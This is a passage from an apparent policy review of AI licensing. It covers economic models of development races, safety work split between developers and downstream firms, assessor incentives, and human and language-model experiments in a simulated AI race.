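In Gan's model, using licences to cut the number of developers from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Licensing all three on condition that they keep to the same research share of 0.06% lowers it to 6%. The limit on pace reduces the risk far more, but only because this limit is extremely strict. It nearly stops capability work and lengthens the race from a year and a half to almost six years.

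Milder limits reduce the risk less. If the common rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most twelve months, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. A common share of 10% gives a 52% chance, about the same as removing one of the three developers. Two racing developers also finish nearly ten months later than three, so much of the authority's gain from excluding one is delay.

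In the main version of the model, total danger depends on how fast developers work, not on how many there are. An authority could therefore slow all developers and leave the market open, and gain at least as much safety as it would by excluding one. Licensing only one developer would also work, because with N = 1 the formula gives a hurdle of r, and a monopolist would choose the slow pace voluntarily. But the state would then depend on a single company whose licence it could hardly revoke.

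The results change if each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger, so that a newcomer raises the risk even when nobody speeds up. Gan's formula for this case gives hurdles of about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, more rivals no longer make each developer race harder, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers. Cutting the number from three to two would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to below 60%, partly because it removes one source of danger. Which version fits better depends on how far the developers' failures have separate causes. A fourth developer may add little danger of its own if they all train similar models by similar methods, but every extra company adds risk if the main worry is that one careless company loses control of its model.

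Most licensing proposals would require safety work but set no speed limit. In the model, if each of the three developers has to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. They speed up because a month's delay removes less danger when more safety research is being done. With the same safety share and a common rule on pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

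This result probably exaggerates how much real developers would speed up. A company that spends 75% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety has none left to serve customers. Developers in the model can do this because revenue during the race does not count in their payoff, but a real company needs revenue to pay its suppliers. Even with the exaggeration, the safety requirement lowers the risk about as much as removing a competitor does.

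A condition that binds only one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three slows to the 0.06% share, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about single firms. According to UChicago Harris, they find that rivals should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and at the values he chose, they don't respond to a small step back by one developer.

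In this model, extra profit makes developers more careful only if it makes the prize smaller relative to the secure business that each developer keeps. Doubling both would change nothing, since π would stay the same. If the prize is worth only as much as the secure business, instead of three times as much, three developers use 8.4% of their computing power for research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it is worth nine times as much, they use 95% and the chance is 81%. The protection argument therefore depends on how a licence distributes profit. A licence that gives each holder a steady income whoever leads should slow the race, but one that promises most of the market to the first developer approved would speed it up.

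### What rivals can see

Gan also describes a way to end the race without limiting the number of developers or their pace. If every developer immediately published all its findings about capabilities, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the developer would count all the danger it adds rather than one Nth of it. The hurdle would fall to r, as it does under the common rule.

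Real publication would fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges. A delay gives the publisher a head start, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. The model also defines catastrophe as a failure or loss of control, so it leaves out people who would use published findings to do harm. Still, the result is a problem for a licence that restricts publication to keep dangerous knowledge in few hands, because secrecy preserves the head start that developers are racing for.

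Firms that can watch each other may slow down even without sharing their work. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g < 1. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at a rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

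The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would harm a firm as much as the changing risk of an actual race. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a slow pace, because either would gain by speeding up. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to a slow pace, and a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer self-sustaining. Between these limits, either outcome is possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, a licence condition on pace could move both firms from the worse outcome to the better one, which they would then have reason to maintain.

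Secrecy makes a slow pace harder to sustain. Suppose a firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, six months after building it. If both have agreed to move at half speed, a firm that secretly moves at full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the other notices. In the middle range, when the maximum danger is also low enough, the firms keep to the slow pace only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in having outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside a developer and report on systems the developer has not yet deployed.

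This is another reason to license training runs as well as releases. If an authority first learns of a model when the developer applies to release it, it is too late to stop the developer from building a secret lead. A long review before release could make the problem worse if it keeps a finished model hidden from rivals for longer.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops development cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology, but the leader always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, both may race until disaster is certain. They always do so if each firm is not confident enough that the other is rational.

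Faster detection does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither stops first. An authority that suspended both licences on the same day would solve this problem.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, and with μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when no team knows any team's capability to 67% when every team knows them all. A leader that learns a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay in front. But the teams in that model choose once and cannot react, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's move. Frontier developers release AI systems repeatedly and watch one another's releases, so the later race models are probably the better guide. An authority might still do harm by announcing that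 a race is close if the developers expect it to end with a single breakthrough.

Competition can also make firms release too little. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release a system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release wins customers and shows everyone whether the technology is safe. When the advantage of going first is large, both firms may release too soon, especially if their systems are so similar that they are probably either both safe or both unsafe. But if private tests are unreliable and a rival's release would reveal a lot about safety, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk.

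A waiting period attached to a release licence would correct premature release but worsen excessive waiting. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk may be justified to prevent premature release. They find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best for neither firm to release early, so excessive waiting is the smaller worry for the most dangerous systems.

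### Assumed inputs and unlicensed rivals

Gan's figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18-month race, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for research and chose κ so that the model would produce the 75%. That number is therefore an input, and the figures for two developers, four developers and the common rule depend on it.

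The direction of these results deserves more confidence than their size. With a starting risk of 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed. The calibration also fails if the race lasts less than about 13 months. Developers in the model choose one research share at the start and keep to it, so they cannot react to a rival's lead or to a warning sign.

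A national licence also cannot bind a developer abroad. If two of the three developers slowed to the common share while a foreign one continued at 50%, the chance of catastrophe by Gan's formula for total danger would be about 40%, compared with 6% if all three complied. The foreign developer might change its pace in response, but models of races between countries give little reason to expect restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", under which rivals deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose. A higher risk of catastrophe widens that region instead of deterring the race. A model of international competition from RAND, an American research institute, likewise suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

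If that is right, excluding a domestic developer may achieve less than the comparison of three developers with two implies. A foreign company could take its place in the race, and the authority would have no power over that company's pace or safety work. A limit on pace would not bind foreign companies either, but the authority would keep its power over every developer in its jurisdiction.

The developers in these models are only the companies racing to build the most capable systems. A downstream firm does not advance the frontier, so refusing it a licence would not slow the race. The models also take the number of racers as given, and none includes a start-up deciding whether entering the market is worth the price of a licence.

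## Models of developers, downstream firms and entrants

Most companies that sell AI products are downstream firms, which build on another company's model and do not compete to develop the most advanced ones. A licence could bind the developer of the underlying model, the downstream firms, or both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that this choice is difficult because downstream firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs.

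Economists have begun to model this choice for ordinary product safety, which concerns faults such as bad legal advice or abusive language that cost a seller money and customers.

### Leaving the safety work to the next firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study one developer and one downstream firm. The developer builds a model with safety level s₀. The downstream firm raises the level to s₁ and sells the product, which earns more the safer it is. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, which the two agree in advance. Their profits are

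developer: δrs₁ − c₀s₀²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine what safety work costs. Because costs rise with the square of the work, it is cheaper for two firms to share a job than for one to do all of it.

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer supplies, since any further work would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also supplies 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

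Suppose an authority licenses only the downstream firm and requires a final safety of 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. The developer can then stop all its safety work, because the downstream firm must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market, and staying still earns the downstream firm a tiny profit. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The table compares this rule with three others, using the formulas of Laufer and colleagues and an equal split of revenue.

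| Minimum safety required | Developer supplies | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the downstream firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
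| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the downstream firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. If revenue is split equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop its safety work, so a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, stopping would cost the developer more in lost revenue than it saved, so it does the same safety work as it would without the rule. The harmful range is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue. With a 10% share, the range would be only 0.475 to 0.5.

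In Laufer and colleagues' version of the example, the firms choose a new split once they know the rule. The split that maximises their joint profit gives the developer about 88% of the revenue. Each firm then does half of the safety work, but the product's safety still reaches only 0.49 and the downstream firm makes no profit. They prove that, with costs of this form, some weak safety minimum for the downstream firm lowers the product's safety at every split that leaves both firms some revenue.

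A strict safety minimum for the downstream firm alone raises safety, but the developer does just enough work to keep that firm in business and takes all the profit. An additional licence fee would drive the downstream firm out of business unless the developer gave up some of that profit. Adding a minimum for the developer leaves final safety at 1 and divides the profit evenly. In this example, licensing the developer as well mainly protects the downstream firm.

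Both firms also earn more with minimums on both than with no rule. They need the law to make their promises binding, because under a private agreement the downstream firm would gain by doing less than it promised once the developer had done its part. A company that asks for regulation may therefore want to hold its business partners to their share of the work, and not only to keep out rivals. The model contains no rivals at either level, so it cannot be used to estimate how often that is the motive.

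### Competition among downstream firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that supplies several competing firms. The firms could be, for example, travel agencies that use the developer's model in their customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, its agency loses money and its reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

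An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the number of safety examples the agency collects itself and n is the number the developer collects. The term b measures how expensive accidents are before any extra training, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's examples because they are less relevant to travel. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the agency's own.

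Each agency has a target for the total and tops up whatever the developer provides. Suppose the target is worth 300 of the agency's own examples. If the developer collects 10,000 examples, which are worth 100 of the agency's, the agency adds 200. If the developer collects 40,000, which are worth 200, the agency adds only 100, and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before.

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from the others, but the industry gains nothing when a customer moves between agencies. Suppose that the agencies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and that doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each of two competing agencies invests 15% more than would maximise the industry's total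 profit, and each of five invests 53% more.

With the same values, each agency's target is 17% lower when there are five agencies than when there are two, because each one sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs. Five agencies are therefore not necessarily safer than two. But the developer gains more from training when it has more customers, because the same training helps all of them. Tsoy finds that total safety investment falls as firms are added to a small market but rises as they are added to a large one, where the developer does all the training itself. A downstream licence that removed a few firms could therefore make a small market slightly safer and a large one less safe.

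A policy's effects also depend on the kind of competition it intensifies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two firms that pay a developer to train its model further on their own data. Policies that intensify price competition can reduce the firms' margins so much that they invest less in quality. These policies help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, whereas policies that intensify competition on quality always help them. The study measures quality and consumer benefit, not accidents, but thinner margins could also affect safety work that customers value.

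### What a licence condition does to the developer

In Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little because bargaining over the fee gives it only part of what its work saves downstream firms. If it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the examples that would maximise industry profit. As long as the agencies top up the developer's examples with their own, this underinvestment is wasteful but does not lower safety, because each agency pays separately for work the developer could have done once.

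A licence that binds only the developer therefore has little effect on final safety unless it is demanding. In the example with a target of 300, the authority would have to require more than 90,000 examples before the chatbots became any safer. A milder requirement only moves work from the agencies to the developer, although this raises the industry's total profit. A requirement on the finished products raises safety as soon as it exceeds the firms' own target. If either requirement is too strict, the developer may leave the market or the downstream firms may decide not to use AI.

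In Tsoy's model, a regulator can transfer part of the existing liability for accidents from the downstream firms to the developer. The developer then raises its fees to match, and every company's safety investment and profit stay the same.

In this model too, protecting a developer from competition does not generally lead it to spend more on safety. When a rival developer could enter, or when customers could switch to an open-weight model, the developer has to charge less but invests the same amount in safety. A licence that kept such rivals out would let the developer charge more without changing its safety investment. Protection matters only if the safety standard is so strict that the developer needs the higher fees to stay in business.

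Weak rules never backfire in Tsoy's model, mainly because of how downstream firms respond to a careless developer. They make up for missing safety work even without a law, so a weak legal minimum gives the developer no new reason to do less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated downstream firm adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a developer that does less safety work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A legal minimum removes this penalty by forcing the downstream firm to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee after doing its safety work and can charge more for a safer AI model, whereas in the model of Laufer and colleagues the firms fix their shares beforehand.

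Which is more realistic probably depends on the fault. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, much as Tsoy assumes. It can do far less about a weakness in the underlying model that only the developer understands, so licensing only downstream firms would put the duty for such faults on the wrong company.

### An easier standard for newcomers

Neither model includes an entrant that competes directly with an incumbent developer. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models this competition. Each company has a stock of training examples and decides how many to label for usefulness and how many for safety. The two aims partly conflict, as when a model trained to be careful hedges too much. Customers choose the model that performs best, but each company must keep its safety violations under a limit. The incumbent's limit is stricter because regulators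 and the public watch large companies more closely.

The researchers calculate how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance. Even an incumbent with unlimited data loses some performance by meeting its safety limit, so an entrant with no limit can match it with a finite amount of data. The data needed falls steeply as the incumbent's loss grows. If extra data helps as much as other researchers have estimated from language models, doubling the loss cuts the data needed to about an eighth.

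The looser standard helps the entrant only when the incumbent has a lot of data. When the incumbent has little, the entrant needs roughly as much data as the incumbent. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the entrant's requirement by about 5.6. Beyond that range, further increases in the incumbent's data don't raise the requirement.

The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it also has to meet a limit. Let D be the extra performance the incumbent gives up because its limit is stricter. Against an incumbent with unlimited data, the data the entrant needs grows as D shrinks. It is proportional to D^−2.94 at first, so halving D multiplies it by almost 8, and to D^−3.94 once D is small, when halving D multiplies it by about 15. If both companies face the same limit, D is zero and the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent.

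A uniform licence would therefore close this way into the market even if applying for it cost nothing. An exemption for small developers would keep it open, but the entrant would succeed by selling a less safe model, and in this simplified market all the customers would move to that model. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety". An authority might end the exemption once a company had grown, which would let entrants win customers before they had to meet the full standard. The study does not cover whether an entrant would survive that change.

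An exemption based on a compute threshold could also cover a frontier model about as capable as those the law was written to control. An entrant that needs much less data also needs less computation, so it could match the performance of models above the threshold while staying below it.

These results depend on safety work making a model less useful. When safety and usefulness are more closely aligned, the entrant needs more data, because the incumbent gives up less by being safe. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training does not reduce usefulness. If this is right for a particular fault, a uniform standard takes no performance advantage away from entrants, and the remaining barrier is the cost of the training and paperwork.

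### Paying assessors to be careful

All these rules require someone to measure safety, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which the government licenses independent private assessors and every AI company must use one. An assessor can be lax, or it can be careful and pay for skilled staff and good tests. Companies see whether their assessor is careful or lax before they decide whether to work safely.

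The researchers compare two ways for the government to pay assessors. A bounty rewards an assessor only for catching an unsafe company. Under what they call a vigilant incentive, every assessor receives a payment but loses it if the government finds that the assessor missed unsafe behaviour.

Suppose that being careful costs an assessor 1 unit, that a careful assessor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a lax one catches none, and that the payment is 1.2 units. Companies behave safely if their assessor is careful and cut corners if it is lax. Under the bounty, a careful assessor has no unsafe companies to catch and loses 1, while a lax one breaks even, so assessors learn to be lax. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful assessor keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a lax one loses its payment and earns nothing, so being careful is more profitable.

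The vigilant payment must exceed the extra cost of careful work divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that a lax assessor catches an unsafe company. If lax assessors caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 times that cost. In simulations with 50 assessors and 50 companies that copied whoever was doing well, the bounty left assessors lax and companies unsafe. The vigilant payment made many but not all assessors careful, because some relaxed after companies had become safe.

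Paying assessors more does not always help. At 1.2 units, they stop investing when companies would cut corners regardless. At a much higher payment, they keep investing and punish companies even where Bova and colleagues think faster development would benefit society more. The vigilant scheme also needs a government that can discover on its own what the assessors missed. A licensing authority could hire assessors to extend its oversight, but it would still need its own experts to check them.

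In the main simulations, the punishment slows an unsafe company to half the speed of a safe one. The researchers considered a complete ban but thought it implausible because governments find it hard to exclude companies already well established in a market.

### Why these models and the race models disagree

In Tsoy's model, an accident happens to one firm while its rivals stay in business. Customers can leave the careless firm, and each additional rival gives them another alternative, whereas a monopolist's customers must either put up with the fault or stop using AI. Competition therefore makes an accident more expensive for the firm that causes it, even though it also leaves the firm with fewer sales from which to recover its safety spending.

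In race models, a catastrophe would destroy careful and careless firms alike, so no rival gains customers from it and competition does not punish the firm responsible. In most of these models, extra rivals also weaken a firm's reasons for caution, because the firms share the danger and compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first.

Tsoy's agencies are not in such a race. They can buy more safety data without losing their place in the market, and they compete for the same customers again the next year.

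Bova and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. Their companies compete for a prize, but in the main version of the model a disaster hurts only the company that cut corners. Suppose skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Without assessors, the companies would together be better off working safely once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but they tend to cut corners until it exceeds 78%. A prize for speed is thus enough to make companies reckless, and the gap between the two thresholds widens when a disaster hurts every company.

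Both families of models can apply to the same company, because a frontier developer sells products while it races to build its next model. Limiting the number of licences is then a poor tool, since refusing some applicants might slow the race but would also leave customers with fewer alternatives when a product is faulty. Regulators could instead apply conditions aimed at catastrophic risk only to frontier training, where there are few developers anyway, and let downstream firms enter freely, subject to any product standards in their field.

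Some harms fit neither family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes intimate images of people without their consent. This harms outsiders and does not threaten the developers as a catastrophe would. The report finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, for catastrophic risks, competition and firms' concern for their own survival both lead firms to take less care than is efficient. It proposes compulsory insurance so that insurers would enforce minimum precautions. Raising or lowering the number of firms is unlikely to do much to reduce harms to outsiders.

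## Experiments with simulated AI races

Race models make assumptions about how developers weigh speed against safety. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by putting people in a simple race, paying them according to their results and counting how often they skip safety precautions. Very few such experiments have simulated AI races, and nobody appears to have published one in which the racers need a licence.

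### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 completed the study. Each player acted as a company competing with one other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move, then saw each other's choice.

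A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Safe moves also earned fewer points. Two safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players could not plan to speed up in the last round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Everyone who finished also received a fixed £2.

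Only a winner who had moved unsafely could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum probability for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had moved unsafely in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

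Under these rules, even a cautious player has an incentive to take a risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always move safely tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe move and the other did not respond, the player who took the risk would win by half a step and, even in the 90% group, have expected earnings of about 99 points.

Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that players would move more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the experimenters added after seeing the first results. That difference is significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controls for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of players in the 10% group and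 23% in the 60% group. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how often they moved unsafely.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Players' choices depended more on what their rivals did. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. At that ratio, a player with a 50% chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

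Players who were behind generally chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead, but the effect depended on what happened in the previous round. The table converts the coefficients of Fernández Domingos and Han's fullest regression into odds.

| Previous round | Odds of an unsafe move when the players are level (both safe = 1) | Change in the odds for a player one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
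| Both safe | 1 | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 1.8 | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | 0.8 | +19% |
| Both unsafe | 2.3 | +23% |

After a safe round, a player who was behind was more likely to start moving unsafely. After both had moved unsafely, players were especially likely to move unsafely again, and being ahead no longer seems to have made them more careful. The 26% reduction is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move.

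All of these patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the experimenters did not assign players to be ahead or behind. Their planned regression, which allows each pair its own general tendency, lowers the 1.8 in the table to about 1.3, which is not quite statistically significant. The rules may also exaggerate the effect of falling behind, because a losing player risked a setback only by catching up. Unsafe moves therefore carried no risk for a player with no chance of catching up, whereas a real developer can cause an accident without ever taking the lead.

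An earlier experiment without an AI scenario supports the idea that losing encourages cheating. In *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, Necker and Paetzel (2022) had 379 people compete in pairs at finding numbers that add up to ten. Each round paid the winner €7.50 and the loser €2.50, and players reported their own scores. When opponents were matched at random, first-round losers went from claiming an average of 1.0 puzzles they hadn't solved to claiming 2.9, while winners went from 3.3 to 2.6. The losers started out more honest, which probably helped them lose, and then cheated about as much as the winners.

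### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models each played the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Humans did so 56% of the time.

People also varied much more than most of the models did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The models also reacted to different things. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it hardly helped predict GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 moved unsafely almost every time when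 the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in races of three, four and five companies.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew, contrary to what most race models would predict. But there were only ten races for each model at each combination of risk and group size, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. By the game's formula, when every company moves safely in a round, each gains 0.33 points if there are three companies but loses 0.2 if there are five. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more rivals from the effect of having less income to pay for safety.

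In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this may be because companies take the lead by making unsafe moves. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

The wording of the prompt often mattered more than the race. Describing the executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised the rate of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of understanding of the game, Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven may have understood more, but their choices are still weak evidence of what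 companies run by people would do.

### Inspectors, fines and entry rules

The group that ran the race with human players has planned to add regulation to it. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a project begun in 2023, includes paid experiments on sanctions, rewards and safety agreements. The only article on its project page, however, is Bova and colleagues' mathematical model of independent assessors. Theory gives a reason to test agreements as well as sanctions. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe developer also holds back useful innovation, while punishing only those that break a voluntary commitment avoids this.

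The closest experiment with human participants studied cheating in an ordinary contest. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, paired 248 people into teams of a contestant who did the work and a manager who took a third of the winnings. Both said whether they wanted to cheat, and a computer picked one answer at random. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort. An audit caught a cheating team 25% of the time, and the fine was 55 or 65 points in a contest worth 90.

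| Who paid the fine | Fine | Contestants choosing to cheat | Managers choosing to cheat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant alone | 55 | 45% | 80% | 62% |
| Contestant alone | 65 | 42% | 80% | 61% |
| Contestant two-thirds, manager one-third | 55 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Contestant two-thirds, manager one-third | 65 | 50% | 56% | 53% |

Cheating fell only when the fine was high and the manager paid part of it. Even then, most choices were to cheat, and the reduction in the second half of the experiment was only marginally significant. Every team faced audits, so the experiment cannot show how much cheating the audits themselves prevented.

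The manager resembles an executive who gains from an early release and leaves the engineers to take the blame. Losing a licence would hurt the company's owners, but it might not deter an executive who expects to have left by then. A licence that made named executives personally responsible would work more like the shared fine.

In the AI race, too, a harsher penalty on its own did little. When the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, the rate of unsafe moves among real players did not change, whereas Pham and colleagues calculate that it would fall from 98% to 2% in the main version of an evolutionary model of the game. The earlier calculations of what a firm would spend to protect a valuable licence assume that the firm responds precisely to expected losses, so they may overstate what a larger rent would achieve.

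Other researchers have simulated regulation with language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models play regulators, developers and users, and the regulators and developers behave better when users trust them fully. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) uses a rule close to a licence, in which the regulator can trust developers or require verification before deployment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates six AI companies and a regulator that can order audits before deployment, impose fines and investigate. The companies learn of these measures only through their effects, so the simulation cannot show whether the threat of an audit deters them.

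Language models also may not respond to sanctions as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. Allowing punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

### Licences that put some firms behind

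Human winners in the simulated AI race moved unsafely 16 percentage points more often than losers, because unsafe moves helped them win. A licensing authority that screened laggards most closely, on the assumption that they cut corners most, would miss developers that had gained their lead by skipping safety work. It would do better to examine what each applicant had done. In *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, a theoretical study, the leader has more reason to cheat than the laggard when audits are rare, and the laggard has more reason when they are common. An authority with few inspectors should therefore probably start with the leaders.

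Licensing could also put newcomers behind if they must wait for approval while incumbents continue to work under licences they already hold. If the associations found in the race between human players are causal, a player one step behind after a safe round would have a 57% chance of moving unsafely, compared with 50% for a player who was level. A rival's unsafe move would have a larger effect, raising the chance to about 65%. The benefit of a licence that visibly stopped incumbents from cutting corners on safety might therefore outweigh the harm of a short delay. Making every developer wait equally long would avoid putting newcomers further behind.

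This concern applies mainly to frontier training. In the simulations, the winner's prize was worth far more than the income from all rounds combined, which resembles a race to build a decisive technology first. A downstream firm that gets its licence a few months late may lose some customers, but it can still earn income from the rest.

### Players and companies

Players in the AI race could win a few pounds in about 20 minutes and could lose only money they had not yet been paid. A company that could lose billions, or go bankrupt, might take a penalty more seriously. It might also take a larger gamble if its investors expected it to win. In a company, executives, engineers, lawyers and boards share these decisions. They can restrain one another or, like Wu and Bayer's managers, push for cheating when somebody else will pay the fine.

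The players also knew exactly which moves were unsafe, how much risk each one added and what their rival had just done. Real developers, by contrast, disagree about which tests are necessary and can hide the ones they skip. Unsafe moves could not hurt anyone outside the game, so the experiment cannot show how much weight a company would give to harming strangers.

Players in the simulated AI race did not pay to enter, and no authority could exclude them. They also could not spend their winnings on extra safety work. An experiment on licensing would have to charge some players for entry, vary how many can enter, and measure whether those facing fewer rivals spend more on safety than the rules require.

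## Evidence from other licensed and regulated industries

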